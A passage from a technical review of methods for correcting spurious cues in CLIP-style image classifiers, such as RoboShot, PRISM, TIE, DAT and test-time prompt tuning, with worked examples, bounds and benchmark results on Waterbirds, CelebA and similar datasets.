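A worse guess at the harmful direction would have made the result worse. If the guessed direction had contained equal parts of water and landbird, removing it would have left the picture with 0.2 towards water and 0.2 towards *waterbird*. The wrong prompt would then have scored 0.20 against −0.20 for the right one, twice the original margin. If the guessed direction includes some landbird, removing it gives the right answer only when the landbird part is less than three-sevenths of the water part.

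Removal also hurts on easy pictures, where the background helps. A waterbird over water, with 0.7 towards water and 0.3 towards waterbird, starts with a score of 0.46 for the right prompt. Subtracting the same 0.9-and-0.1 direction lowers that to 0.24. The answer is still right, but on real pictures some easy cases will be misclassified after removal. Adila and colleagues found that removal widened the gap between the right and the wrong class on pictures where cue and class conflict, and narrowed it where they agree.

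### What the theorems promise

Adila and colleagues also proved two theorems about how accurate the language model's guesses need to be. They treat an embedding as a mixture of $k$ concepts at right angles to one another, some harmful, some helpful and the rest irrelevant. Each direction obtained from the language model has a fixed weight $\gamma$ on the concept it should capture, plus a random weight on every other concept. These random weights average zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise. If $\alpha_s$ is the picture's original weight on harmful concept $s$ and $A_s$ is its weight after RoboShot, then

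$$|\mathbb{E}A_s|\ \le\ \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2}\,|\alpha_s|\ +\ \sum_{t\neq s}\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\,|\alpha_s|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random errors and the sum runs over the other harmful and helpful directions. The first term usually dominates. With 100 concepts and $\gamma=1$, a noise of 0.03 makes it 99 × 0.0009, so about 9% of the harmful weight can remain. At a noise of 0.1 it is 99%, and the bound promises almost nothing.

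The method does better than that bound suggests. The paper's appendix has a tighter version for removal without amplification, in which the first term becomes

$$\frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2+(k-1)\,\sigma^2}\,|\alpha_s|$$

This leaves about 8% behind at a noise of 0.03 and 50% at 0.1. At 0.1, each error is small, but the 99 errors together are about as long as the correct part of the direction. The direction therefore points roughly 45 degrees away from the real cue.

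The theorem on helpful concepts gives a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}A_r\ \ge\ \Big(1+\frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2+(k-1)\,\sigma^2}\Big)\alpha_r$$

A perfect guess doubles the helpful weight. In the same example, a noise of 0.03 multiplies it by at least 1.92 and a noise of 0.1 by at least 1.50. This theorem also assumes that the picture's weights on the harmful concepts are zero or negative, which the proof uses to drop a term. That looks like a mistake, because the written-out term contains the helpful weight, not the harmful one, so removal should slightly reduce the helpful weight. Another bound in the appendix limits this loss to $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ of the weight for each removed direction, which is 1% at a noise of 0.1.

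The theorems also assume that errors are random and average out to zero, which is a more serious limitation. If CLIP's embedding of "water background" always leans towards waterbirds because the two often appear together on the web, the error is systematic and the theorems do not cover it. They also describe average weights, not accuracy. Adila and colleagues checked the theorems in a simulation, where RoboShot worked well up to a noise of 10–20% of the signal. But the simulation had only three concepts, which makes the first term of the bound just 8% even at a noise of 0.2.

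### RoboShot's results on images

The original experiments date from 2023 and used ChatGPT as the language model. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of them, including separate tests of removal and amplification. CXR14, in the last row, is a set of chest X-rays, and the task was to detect a collapsed lung.

| Benchmark and model | Uncorrected | Removal only | Amplification only | Both |
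|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| PACS, ViT-B/32 | 82.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
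| PACS, ALIGN | 77.1% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| VLCS, ViT-B/32 | 20.5% | 22.7% | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| CXR14, BiomedCLIP | 28.9% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 41.6% |

The full method raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 17 combinations of image dataset and model and lowered it in the other three, all of which are in the table. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 15.98% "with trivial decrease in overall accuracy". This is probably a relative gain, though slightly larger than the published tables support, and it is too large to be in percentage points. Averaged over all 25 combinations in the results tables, eight of them text classification, the gain is 6.4 points, or 12.9% of the starting average. For images alone, it is 7.4 points, or 14.4%.

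Overall accuracy also sometimes fell substantially. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0% with ViT-B/32 but fell from 88.7% to 79.9% with ViT-L/14, from 90.1% to 78.5% with AltCLIP and from 72.0% to 50.9% with ALIGN. In a two-class task, 50.9% is close to guessing. On CelebA, the average rose by about 4 to 5 points with every model.

The largest gain was with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, where the uncorrected model's low accuracy is also hard to explain. The appendix lists the class prompts as "a landbird" and "a waterbird", although Ye and colleagues say the experiment used the wording "an image of". With "a waterbird", Pang and colleagues got about twice the accuracy from the uncorrected model.

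The benefit of each half of the method, removal and amplification, depends on the dataset. CLIP gained mainly from removal on Waterbirds and CelebA, where one cue is the main problem, and more from amplification on PACS and VLCS, where the groups differ in style or source. Adila and colleagues suggest that when the full method fails, one half alone can still beat the uncorrected model. This happened with ALIGN on Waterbirds and PACS, but one dataset needed amplification and the other removal, and a user would need labelled pictures to know which to use. Neither half helped AltCLIP on CelebA.

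Adila and colleagues examined ALIGN's embeddings of the phrases for Waterbirds and found that the harmful and helpful directions were almost indistinguishable. Removing one kind therefore also removed much of the other, as with the equal-parts direction in the landbird example. In their analysis, the loss on pictures where cue and class agree outweighed the gain on the others.

Weaker language models gave worse results, as the theorems would predict. Adila and colleagues repeated the tests on ViT-B/32 with three other language models, all of them old by now:

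| Source of the phrases | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 20.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.4% | 80.5% | 86.3% | 33.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 20.5% |
| GPT-2 | 39.9% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 26.1% |
| LLaMA | 36.5% | 82.0% | 71.9% | 18.2% |

With the three weaker language models, RoboShot scores below the uncorrected classifier in five of twelve results and ties it in one. The paper nevertheless concludes that RoboShot still outperforms the uncorrected classifier when it uses weaker language models.

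Making the directions orthogonal is essential with more than two classes. PACS has seven, and comparing them in pairs yields many directions that point almost the same way. Without this step, amplification repeatedly pushes the embedding along nearly the same line, and worst-group accuracy on PACS with ViT-B/32 fell from 86.3% to 33.0%. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, the same model did better without the step (62.5%) than with it (54.4%).

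### Learning the correction from written scenes

Phrases such as "water background" describe a cue in isolation, while the model meets it together with a class. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, therefore ask a language model to suggest the spurious attributes and then to write short scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute. For pandas and camels, this would include a panda in a desert and a camel in a bamboo forest. CLIP's text encoder turns the descriptions into embeddings, and these serve as training data for a matrix $P$. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

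$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a\neq a'}\big(1-\langle Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a',y}\rangle\big)+\sum_{a}\sum_{y\neq y'}\max\big(0,\ \langle Pt_{a,y},Pt_{a,y'}\rangle-m\big)$$

where $t_{a,y}$ is the embedding of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$. The first sum pulls together descriptions of the same class with different attributes, so the panda in the desert moves closer to the panda in the bamboo. The second sum pushes apart descriptions of different classes that share an attribute, but only while their similarity exceeds the margin $m$. Classification then compares $P$ times the picture's embedding with $P$ times each class prompt. CLIP stays frozen, and the training uses no pictures.

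A simpler version, PRISM-mini, skips the training. It embeds the language model's list of spurious attributes, builds $P_0$ from those embeddings and applies it to the embeddings of both pictures and prompts. This is the plain projection of Chuang and colleagues, except that the attributes come from a language model. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
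|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 36.4% | 38.3% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 62.0% | 82.6% | 70.3% |
| PRISM | 84.2% | 70.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% |

With ViT-L/14, PRISM also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 89.3% to 93.6% and lowered it on CelebA by less than a percentage point. PRISM-mini did nearly as well on CelebA with ViT-L/14 but made ResNet-50 worse on that dataset. The calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues had started from almost the same point with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and reached 74.0%, which is higher than PRISM. The average accuracies are not comparable, because the two papers evidently weight the groups differently.

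PRISM relies on the idea that CLIP makes the same mistakes with texts as with pictures, so a correction learned from one will carry over to the other. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. The worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for the texts and 38.3% for the Waterbirds pictures, which they take as confirmation. The match was only partial, however, because CLIP classified 87.6% of the pictures correctly in the group where it did worst on texts.

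Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the language model used. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, it was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini, 77.9% with o1, 68.3% with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two did worse than the uncorrected classifier, which reached 72.8%. Average accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it was highest with Llama (90.1%) and second-highest with DeepSeek (89.2%). General ability is not a safe guide either, since o1, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o mini.

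Molahasani and colleagues call the method "data-free", and it trains without images, but its settings still have to be chosen. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.01 for CelebA. They also found that worst-group accuracy, which takes labels to measure, peaked at a margin of 0.6 and at an intermediate number of scene descriptions.

### How many directions a cue takes up

Subtracting a single direction assumes that the cue lies along one line. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested this assumption on FairFace, a dataset of face photographs labeled by gender, race and age. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process.

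Before any removal, a linear classifier could predict gender from the embeddings with 94.7% accuracy. Removing one direction lowered this only to 92.9%. Removing five lowered it to 67.7%, and removing ten to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for race fell from 71.4% to 27.5% after five directions were removed and 19.1% after ten, where guessing would give 14.3%. Zhao and colleagues also tried an earlier method that overwrites the 100 embedding coordinates, out of 512, that best predict gender. Accuracy was still 94.0%, so gender is not confined to particular coordinates either.

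Attributes also overlap. Removing ten directions for age cut the accuracy for *gender* to 55.5%, slightly lower than removing ten gender directions did, although removing the gender directions barely changed the accuracy for race and age. Someone who removes age may therefore lose other information without noticing. To limit this loss, Zhao and colleagues add back a neutral value along the removed directions, taken from the average of the pictures on which a classifier was least certain of the attribute. Their procedure needs an attribute label for every training picture, so someone who has only class names cannot use it.

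Classification does not require removing a cue completely. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the image embedding's component along the difference between the two prompt embeddings. Gender information at right angles to that difference can stay in the embedding without affecting whether the model predicts "blond". Removing one direction may therefore still be useful despite the 92.9%, although that figure makes it unlikely that a single phrase captures everything that matters.

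A small experiment by Adila and colleagues supports this. When they ran RoboShot on Waterbirds with only "land" and "water" as the harmful concepts, worst-group accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged their embeddings, so that incidental content such as cattle or sky would cancel out. With the averaged directions, worst-group accuracy reached 55.1%, but average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%. In another test, both accuracies rose almost in proportion to the number of phrases from the language model.

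*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applies a related subtraction to models that describe pictures and sometimes mention things that are not in them. It removes the main patterns of variation in text embeddings from the image embeddings, so nobody has to name a cue. These statistical patterns may or may not match the cue that causes a particular classification error.

### Removing only part of the attribute

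Removing more directions increases the risk of removing something useful. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, trace part of the problem to what goes into the matrix $A$. Suppose the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" is a "doctor" part plus a gender part, and the embedding for a female doctor is the same "doctor" part minus the gender part. Projecting out both embeddings removes every combination of them, including their sum, which contains only the "doctor" part. Projecting out their difference removes only gender. Lian and colleagues direct this criticism at PRISM-mini and at the plain projection of Chuang and colleagues. The criticism does not apply to RoboShot, which already uses differences.

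Their own method starts from a named attribute such as gender. GPT-5 writes several versions of the prompt for each group ("a man doctor", "a masculine doctor"). The average embedding of a group's prompts represents that group, and the differences between these averages define the attribute's directions. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek v3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no difference, probably because rewording a prompt is much easier than identifying which cue causes CLIP's errors.

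The method then removes only part of the attribute. Take an embedding of length 1 whose part along the attribute has length 0.6 and whose remaining part has length 0.8, which is consistent because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let the corrected embedding also have length 1, with $\alpha$ as the length of its attribute part. There are two losses to balance, the amount of attribute left and the similarity to the original that the correction gives up:

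$$L(\alpha)=\alpha,\qquad V(\alpha)=1-0.6\,\alpha-0.8\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

Doing nothing means $\alpha=0.6$, with no similarity lost. Full projection means $\alpha=0$ and costs 0.2 in similarity. Lian and colleagues divide each loss by its maximum, here 0.6 and 0.2, and choose the $\alpha$ at which the two fractions are equal. Their theorem gives this point directly. With $e_{\parallel}$ and $e_{\perp}$ for the lengths of the two parts,

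$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{E-e_{\perp}\sqrt{E^2-e_{\parallel}^2}}{E^2+e_{\perp}^2},\qquad E=e_{\parallel}+\frac{1-e_{\perp}}{e_{\parallel}}$$

In the example, $E=0.933$ and $\alpha^{*}=0.239$. The correction reduces the attribute from 0.6 to 0.239, removing about 60% of it. This lowers similarity by 0.080, about 40% of the loss from removing the attribute completely.

The balance is a convention, not a property of the task. Equalising the two losses without first dividing them by their maxima would put both at about 0.13. The formula also gives nearly the same result for every embedding and cannot remove more when a cue does more harm. The share of the attribute that remains is about 38% when the attribute part is small and approaches 50% only when that part makes up almost all of the embedding.

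When removal is partial, it matters whether one corrects the pictures, the prompts or both. In the landbird example, the background contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the wrong score. If 40% of the water component remains in the picture and the prompts are unchanged, the contribution falls to 0.11. If 40% also remains in the prompts, it falls to 0.045. Lian and colleagues found in experiments that correcting both kinds of embedding reduced bias more than correcting either alone.

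The guarantee in the paper's title is that the cosine similarity between a picture and a text can change by at most $\sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$, where $V_I$ and $V_T$ are the similarity losses of the picture and the text. If both losses are 0.080, the bound is 0.80. That is very loose, because Adila and colleagues measured average similarities of only 0.21 to 0.25 between CLIP's embeddings of simple concepts and matching pictures. A change far smaller than the bound could reverse the order of two classes. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the geometry of the embeddings and not for accuracy on a task.

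They tested the method on fairness between groups of people, not on Waterbirds. One test used CelebA's blond-hair task with ViT-L/14 and four groups defined by gender and age. For each class, they averaged the differences between groups in the share of pictures classified correctly, and they reported the larger average as the gap. Partial removal reduced the gap from 45.0 to 40.1 points, and RoboShot reduced it to 40.0. The F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 with partial removal but fell to 52.3 with RoboShot. On FACET's photographs of people in 18 occupations, partial removal reduced the gap from 49.8 to 47.5 points and left F1 practically unchanged, at 70.7 against 70.8. In these tests, partial removal mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with full removal, but large gaps between the groups remained.

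## Corrections that use unlabelled or reference images

A text prompt can suggest a direction for the background, but pictures from the task are needed to measure how strongly the background affects the model's image embeddings and to see how the model embeds a waterbird on land. Several methods use such pictures while leaving the model frozen. Some need no labels, while others use labels even though they are described as zero-shot in their papers.

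### TIE: moving embeddings by a measured distance

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, proposed a method called TIE. For each value $a$ of the spurious attribute, it embeds a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" and rescales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v_a$. It then shifts the embedding $h$ of every picture with that background:

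$$h'=h-\delta_a v_a,\qquad \delta_a=\mathbb{E}\,[\langle h,v_a\rangle]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over pictures with background $a$. TIE subtracts the same average component along $v_a$ for every picture with that background, whereas projection would subtract each picture's own component.

With two classes, TIE simply moves the decision threshold. Let $d$ be the embedding of the waterbird prompt minus that of the landbird prompt, so that the model predicts "waterbird" when $\langle h,d\rangle$ is positive. After the shift, the score is

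$$\langle h',d\rangle=\langle h,d\rangle-\delta_a\langle v_a,d\rangle$$

The last term is a constant for each background. It raises the score that pictures with a water background need to count as waterbirds, and lowers it for pictures with a land background. Pictures with the same background keep their order from most to least waterbird-like.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and average 2 for waterbirds on water and 0 for landbirds on water. The classifier then gets 97.7% of these waterbirds right but only 50% of the landbirds. Subtracting 1 from every score on water changes the averages to 1 and −1, and accuracy becomes 84.1% for both. Lu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, the best possible shift is the one that moves the midpoint between the two class averages to zero.

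Finding that midpoint requires class labels, so TIE uses the average over all pictures with the same background. This could be a poor substitute when most pictures on water show waterbirds. Lu and colleagues tested whether the components along $v_a$ differ between the classes on Waterbirds. They found no significant difference and concluded that the averages are equal, which a non-significant test does not prove. They have better evidence from trying a range of distances with two CLIP models, where the estimated distance was close to the best one.

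A constant shift should also tolerate a badly worded prompt better than projection does. If the direction includes some "landbird", projection removes more of the bird from the pictures where the bird is clearest, while TIE moves all the pictures equally. Lu and colleagues compared TIE with RoboShot, which uses projection, on all 36 pairings of six land phrases with six water phrases, and TIE had much higher worst-group accuracy.

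TIE requires a background label for every picture it classifies, which few users would have. A variant called TIE* infers the background by choosing the background prompt whose CLIP embedding is most similar to the picture's. If it chooses the wrong background, it moves the picture's embedding in the wrong direction. In the example above, if CLIP misidentified the background of a landbird on water as land, 1 would be added to the picture's score, and the chance of classifying it correctly would fall from 50% to 15.9%. Lu and colleagues found that such errors cause most of TIE*'s failures.

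The guesses depend on how the background prompts are worded. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, TIE* had a worst-group accuracy of 56.1% when the prompts were bare labels and 67.6% when they began "A photo with a spurious feature". With ViT-L/14, replacing "land" and "water" with the vaguer "ground" and "fluid" lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 54.0%.

### DAT: comparing a picture with reference pictures

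Hasanebrahimi and colleagues published a method called DAT in June 2026. It uses a set of reference pictures for each group, such as landbirds on water, and checks whether a new picture lies among them. It chooses the references one at a time so that their average embedding stays close to the whole group's average.

For a new picture with embedding $z$, the method finds the $k$ nearest references in group $(y,a)$, written $N_k(z)$, and computes a density score:

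$$D_{y,a}(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\frac{r_k(z)}{r_k(o)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference. A score of 1 means that the picture is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. A higher score means that it lies in a sparser region, away from the core of the group. DAT uses the score to reduce the picture's similarity $s_{y,a}$ to a prompt naming both class and background:

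$$\tilde s_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}(z)+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how much density counts, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. DAT also averages each class's rescaled similarities with its similarity to the ordinary class prompt. The class score is the largest value among the rescaled similarities and this average.

In an example with invented numbers and $k=2$, an image of a landbird over water is 0.60 away from its second-nearest reference among waterbirds on water. For its two nearest references in that group, the distance to their own second-nearest reference is 0.50. The density score for the group is therefore 0.60/0.50 = 1.20. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other groups.

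| Group | Similarity | Density score | Rescaled, $\lambda=1$ | Rescaled, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.176 | 0.024 |
| Landbird on water | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.176 | 0.024 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.208 | 0.040 |

Before rescaling, "waterbird on water" has the highest score by 0.01. If the class prompts score 0.23 for landbird and 0.25 for waterbird, the final class scores at $\lambda=1$ are 0.240 for landbird and 0.211 for waterbird. At $\lambda=10$, the landbird score is still 0.240, but the waterbird score falls to 0.105.

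Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used $\lambda=10$ on three of their four datasets. At that value, density matters far more than the prompts. A 5% higher density score cuts a similarity by almost 40%, while CLIP's similarities to competing prompts often differ by only a few per cent. The method then works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the examples it most resembles.

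### What knowing the attribute is worth

DAT also has a starred variant, DAT*, in which CLIP predicts the background of the reference pictures. Comparing each method with its starred variant shows roughly how much knowing the attribute affects worst-group accuracy, which the table reports. COVID-19 is a set of chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute, and FMoW contains satellite pictures of 62 kinds of place, with the world region as the attribute.

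| Task and model | Uncorrected | TIE | TIE* | DAT | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 71.4% | 61.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 53.0% | 34.1% | 75.1% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 84.6% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
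| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 20.2% | 19.8% | 27.8% | 18.6% |

Knowing the background of each test picture adds 10 to 19 points to TIE's result on Waterbirds, but knowing gender adds less than 3 points on CelebA, probably because CLIP recognises gender in portraits more reliably than it does the backgrounds in Waterbirds. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, TIE* does slightly worse than no correction. Lu and colleagues suspect that, for this model, the direction taken from text does not match the direction of the background in the image embeddings.

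DAT does not require knowing the background of a test image, so comparing DAT with DAT* tests the value of attribute labels on the reference images. On Waterbirds, however, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also changed the strength, setting it to 10 for DAT and 1 for DAT*. The 3.6-point gap with ViT-L/14 therefore does not isolate the effect of those labels.

Some errors in the reference labels may also matter more than others. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues corrupted 15% of the group assignments on Waterbirds, DAT's worst-group accuracy changed by less than a point with each model. CLIP's own errors may do more damage because they are not random. The Waterbirds training set has roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. If CLIP mistook the background of one in ten of those on water, over 100 would be added to the candidates for the waterbirds-on-land references, outnumbering the real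 ones.

On the COVID-19 X-rays, using guessed attribute labels gave a result 7 points better than using true ones, but this may be chance. The published averages fit a test set of 144 X-rays (DAT's 75.69% is 109 out of 144), or 36 per group on average. In a group of that size, 7 points is two or three X-rays, which is not good evidence that guessed labels can beat true ones.

A user who can't rely on CLIP's guesses can get much of the missing information from a small set of labels. Lu and colleagues labelled only the backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 Waterbirds training images, trained a small image network to recognise them, and used its predictions in place of CLIP's. With 1,000 labels, TIE on ViT-B/32 performed nearly as well as it did with the true backgrounds. Telling land from water also takes less expertise than identifying the birds.

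### How much data a "zero-shot" method may use

The TIE and DAT papers both describe their methods as zero-shot, but each method uses more than class names. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, TIE's public code computes the shift distances from the training pictures. TIE* doesn't need labels for these pictures, so it suits someone who can name the attribute and has a stock of unlabelled pictures, but not someone who must classify the first picture without any others.

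DAT uses much more. With 56 reference pictures for each of the four Waterbirds groups, it needs 224 pictures whose class and background are known. These include every waterbird on land in the training set. Someone labelling random pictures from a similar collection would have to label about 4,800 to find 56 waterbirds on land. The algorithm also ignores the prompt for any group with fewer references than the chosen number, so a user can't avoid this labelling by supplying fewer pictures of the rare group.

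DAT* also needs class labels, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call it "label-free". In their formulas, CLIP predicts only the attribute of each reference image, and the class comes from the dataset.

The need to choose settings is another hidden requirement. The strength is 10 on Waterbirds, COVID-19 and FMoW but 1 on CelebA, and the number of references per group ranges from 40 to 128. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that results with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds are stable over a wide range of settings. However, they give no rule for choosing the strength on a new task, and comparing strengths would require labelled images.

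In an appendix, the DAT paper defends calling the method zero-shot on the grounds that it never sees samples from the target domain during training and updates no model parameters. The paper adds that competing methods also use extra data, citing TIE's training images and RoboShot's "label-free adaptation" extension. It argues that the comparisons are fair because DAT needs only small, fixed reference sets.

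DAT is better described as a few-shot correction than a zero-shot one, because its references are labelled examples of every class, taken from the same benchmark as the test pictures. The definition of zero-shot cited in the defence covers classes for which the model has seen no examples. Storing examples and comparing new pictures with them is a way of learning from labels, even when no weights change. The defence is right about TIE and right that nobody trains CLIP, but its point about RoboShot concerns the wrong version. The version in DAT's results tables is the basic one, which uses no pictures. DAT should be compared with other methods that use the same 224 labelled pictures, such as a linear probe, but the paper reports no such comparison.

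The DAT paper includes a simpler baseline, mean-centring, which subtracts average embeddings to reduce the overall offset between images and texts. In principle, this requires no labels. Combined with prompts that name the background, it reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 58.9% with ViT-B/32, 66.5% with ViT-L/14 and 58.4% with ResNet-50, compared with 61.2%, 61.6% and 34.1% for TIE*. For someone with unlabelled images and a suspected cue, the simpler method looks at least as good as TIE* on this benchmark.

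### Adapting to pictures as they arrive

Test-time adaptation doesn't need images collected in advance. Episodic methods adapt the model to one image and then reset it, while online methods carry information from earlier images to later ones.

Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, is an episodic method from 2022 on which many later ones build. It treats the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", as a list of adjustable numbers. For each picture, it works as follows:

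1. Make several dozen randomly altered copies, for example by cropping the picture.
2. Classify each copy and keep the ones with the most confident predictions.
3. Average the predictions for those copies and adjust the prompt to make the average more confident.
4. Classify the picture with the adjusted prompt, then restore the original one.

Confidence here means low entropy. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the entropy is

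$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is 0.69 for a two-class prediction of 50% and 50%, and 0.33 for one of 90% and 10%. TPT minimises $H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the copies it kept. This helps when the copies with confident predictions show the object clearly, but a lake can also make a model confident that a landbird is a waterbird, and TPT then strengthens that mistake.

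*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) tested TPT on tasks of this kind with CLIP ViT-B/32. TPT lowered worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 34.4% on Waterbirds and from 66.4% to 55.3% on a task with camels and deer, but raised it from 42.0% to 72.5% on a task with spiders and crabs.

An earlier method, SEraser, instead adjusts the prompt to make the model as uncertain as possible when given only the background. It reached 65.3% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group. BiPrompt, which adds a correction to the class prompts, reached 66.6%. Both used a separate segmentation model to find the background. Masking the background without any tuning reached 51.5%, so it gave about half of the gain over plain CLIP. The results carry over only partly to BLIP-2, another image-and-text model, where BiPrompt reached 35.5% and masking 35.1%.

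Many online methods use a cache of earlier pictures instead of tuning a prompt. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, describe the usual design. The cache stores the embeddings of confidently classified pictures under the classes that CLIP predicted for them. When it is full, a more confident picture replaces the least confident one. A new picture gets a bonus for each class according to its similarity $x$ to that class's stored pictures:

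$$A(x)=\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-x)}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, for example, a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.61 to the class's score, while a similarity of 0.6 adds only 0.14. This works if the stored predictions are right. Liang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the cached predictions fell as testing went on, because confidence is a poor indicator of correctness when the data have shifted. In a task like Waterbirds, the cache could fill with pictures of landbirds over lakes misclassified as "waterbird", which would then make the model more likely to put similar pictures in the same class.

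### The re-evaluation of test-time adaptation

Papers on test-time adaptation often copy the results of earlier methods instead of running them again, even when the prompts or model versions differ. For *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran eight episodic and seven online methods under the same conditions. Ten of their 15 datasets had fine-grained or specialised classes, such as aircraft models, and the other five came from the ImageNet family, including sketches and unusually hard photographs. All methods used the prompt "a photo of a …" and the settings their inventors recommended.

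The table gives selected results for CLIP's ResNet-50. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on the ten specialised datasets.

| Method | Kind | Accuracy, specialised datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet family | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | none | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.7% |
| TPT | episodic | 57.8% | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| C-TPT | episodic | 57.4% | 46.2% | 6.6% |
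| ZERO | episodic | 55.8% | 47.5% | no probabilities |
| TDA | online | 58.1% | 45.8% | 9.2% |
| BoostAdapter | online | 58.6% | 48.1% | 17.3% |
| ECALP | online | 59.4% | 46.1% | 32.2% |

On ResNet-50, none of the later episodic methods tested beat TPT on the specialised datasets, and the best one on the ImageNet family beat it by 0.3 points. Online methods did better on the specialised datasets, where earlier images apparently help. On SigLIP, six of the seven episodic methods lowered accuracy on the specialised datasets, though the best gained 4.5 points on the ImageNet family. Most methods gained little on models that were already fine-tuned.

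Accuracy gains came with less trustworthy confidence. Calibration error rose with every method for which it was measured, and it was by far the largest for ECALP, the most accurate method on the specialised datasets. Sheng and colleagues also removed half of the class names and tested whether low confidence identified the images that no longer fitted any class. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, plain CLIP scored 66.2 and the episodic methods scored between 62.1 and 65.6. Sending low-confidence cases to a person for review would therefore give somewhat less protection with these methods.

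With online methods, one bad picture can also affect later ones. When Sheng and colleagues mixed deliberately altered pictures into the stream, five of eight methods lost more than a point of accuracy on the ordinary pictures. On satellite images, one of them fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, well below plain CLIP's 23.1%.

The study has an important gap for anyone worried about spurious cues, because it doesn't measure worst-group accuracy, which TPT lowered on Waterbirds.

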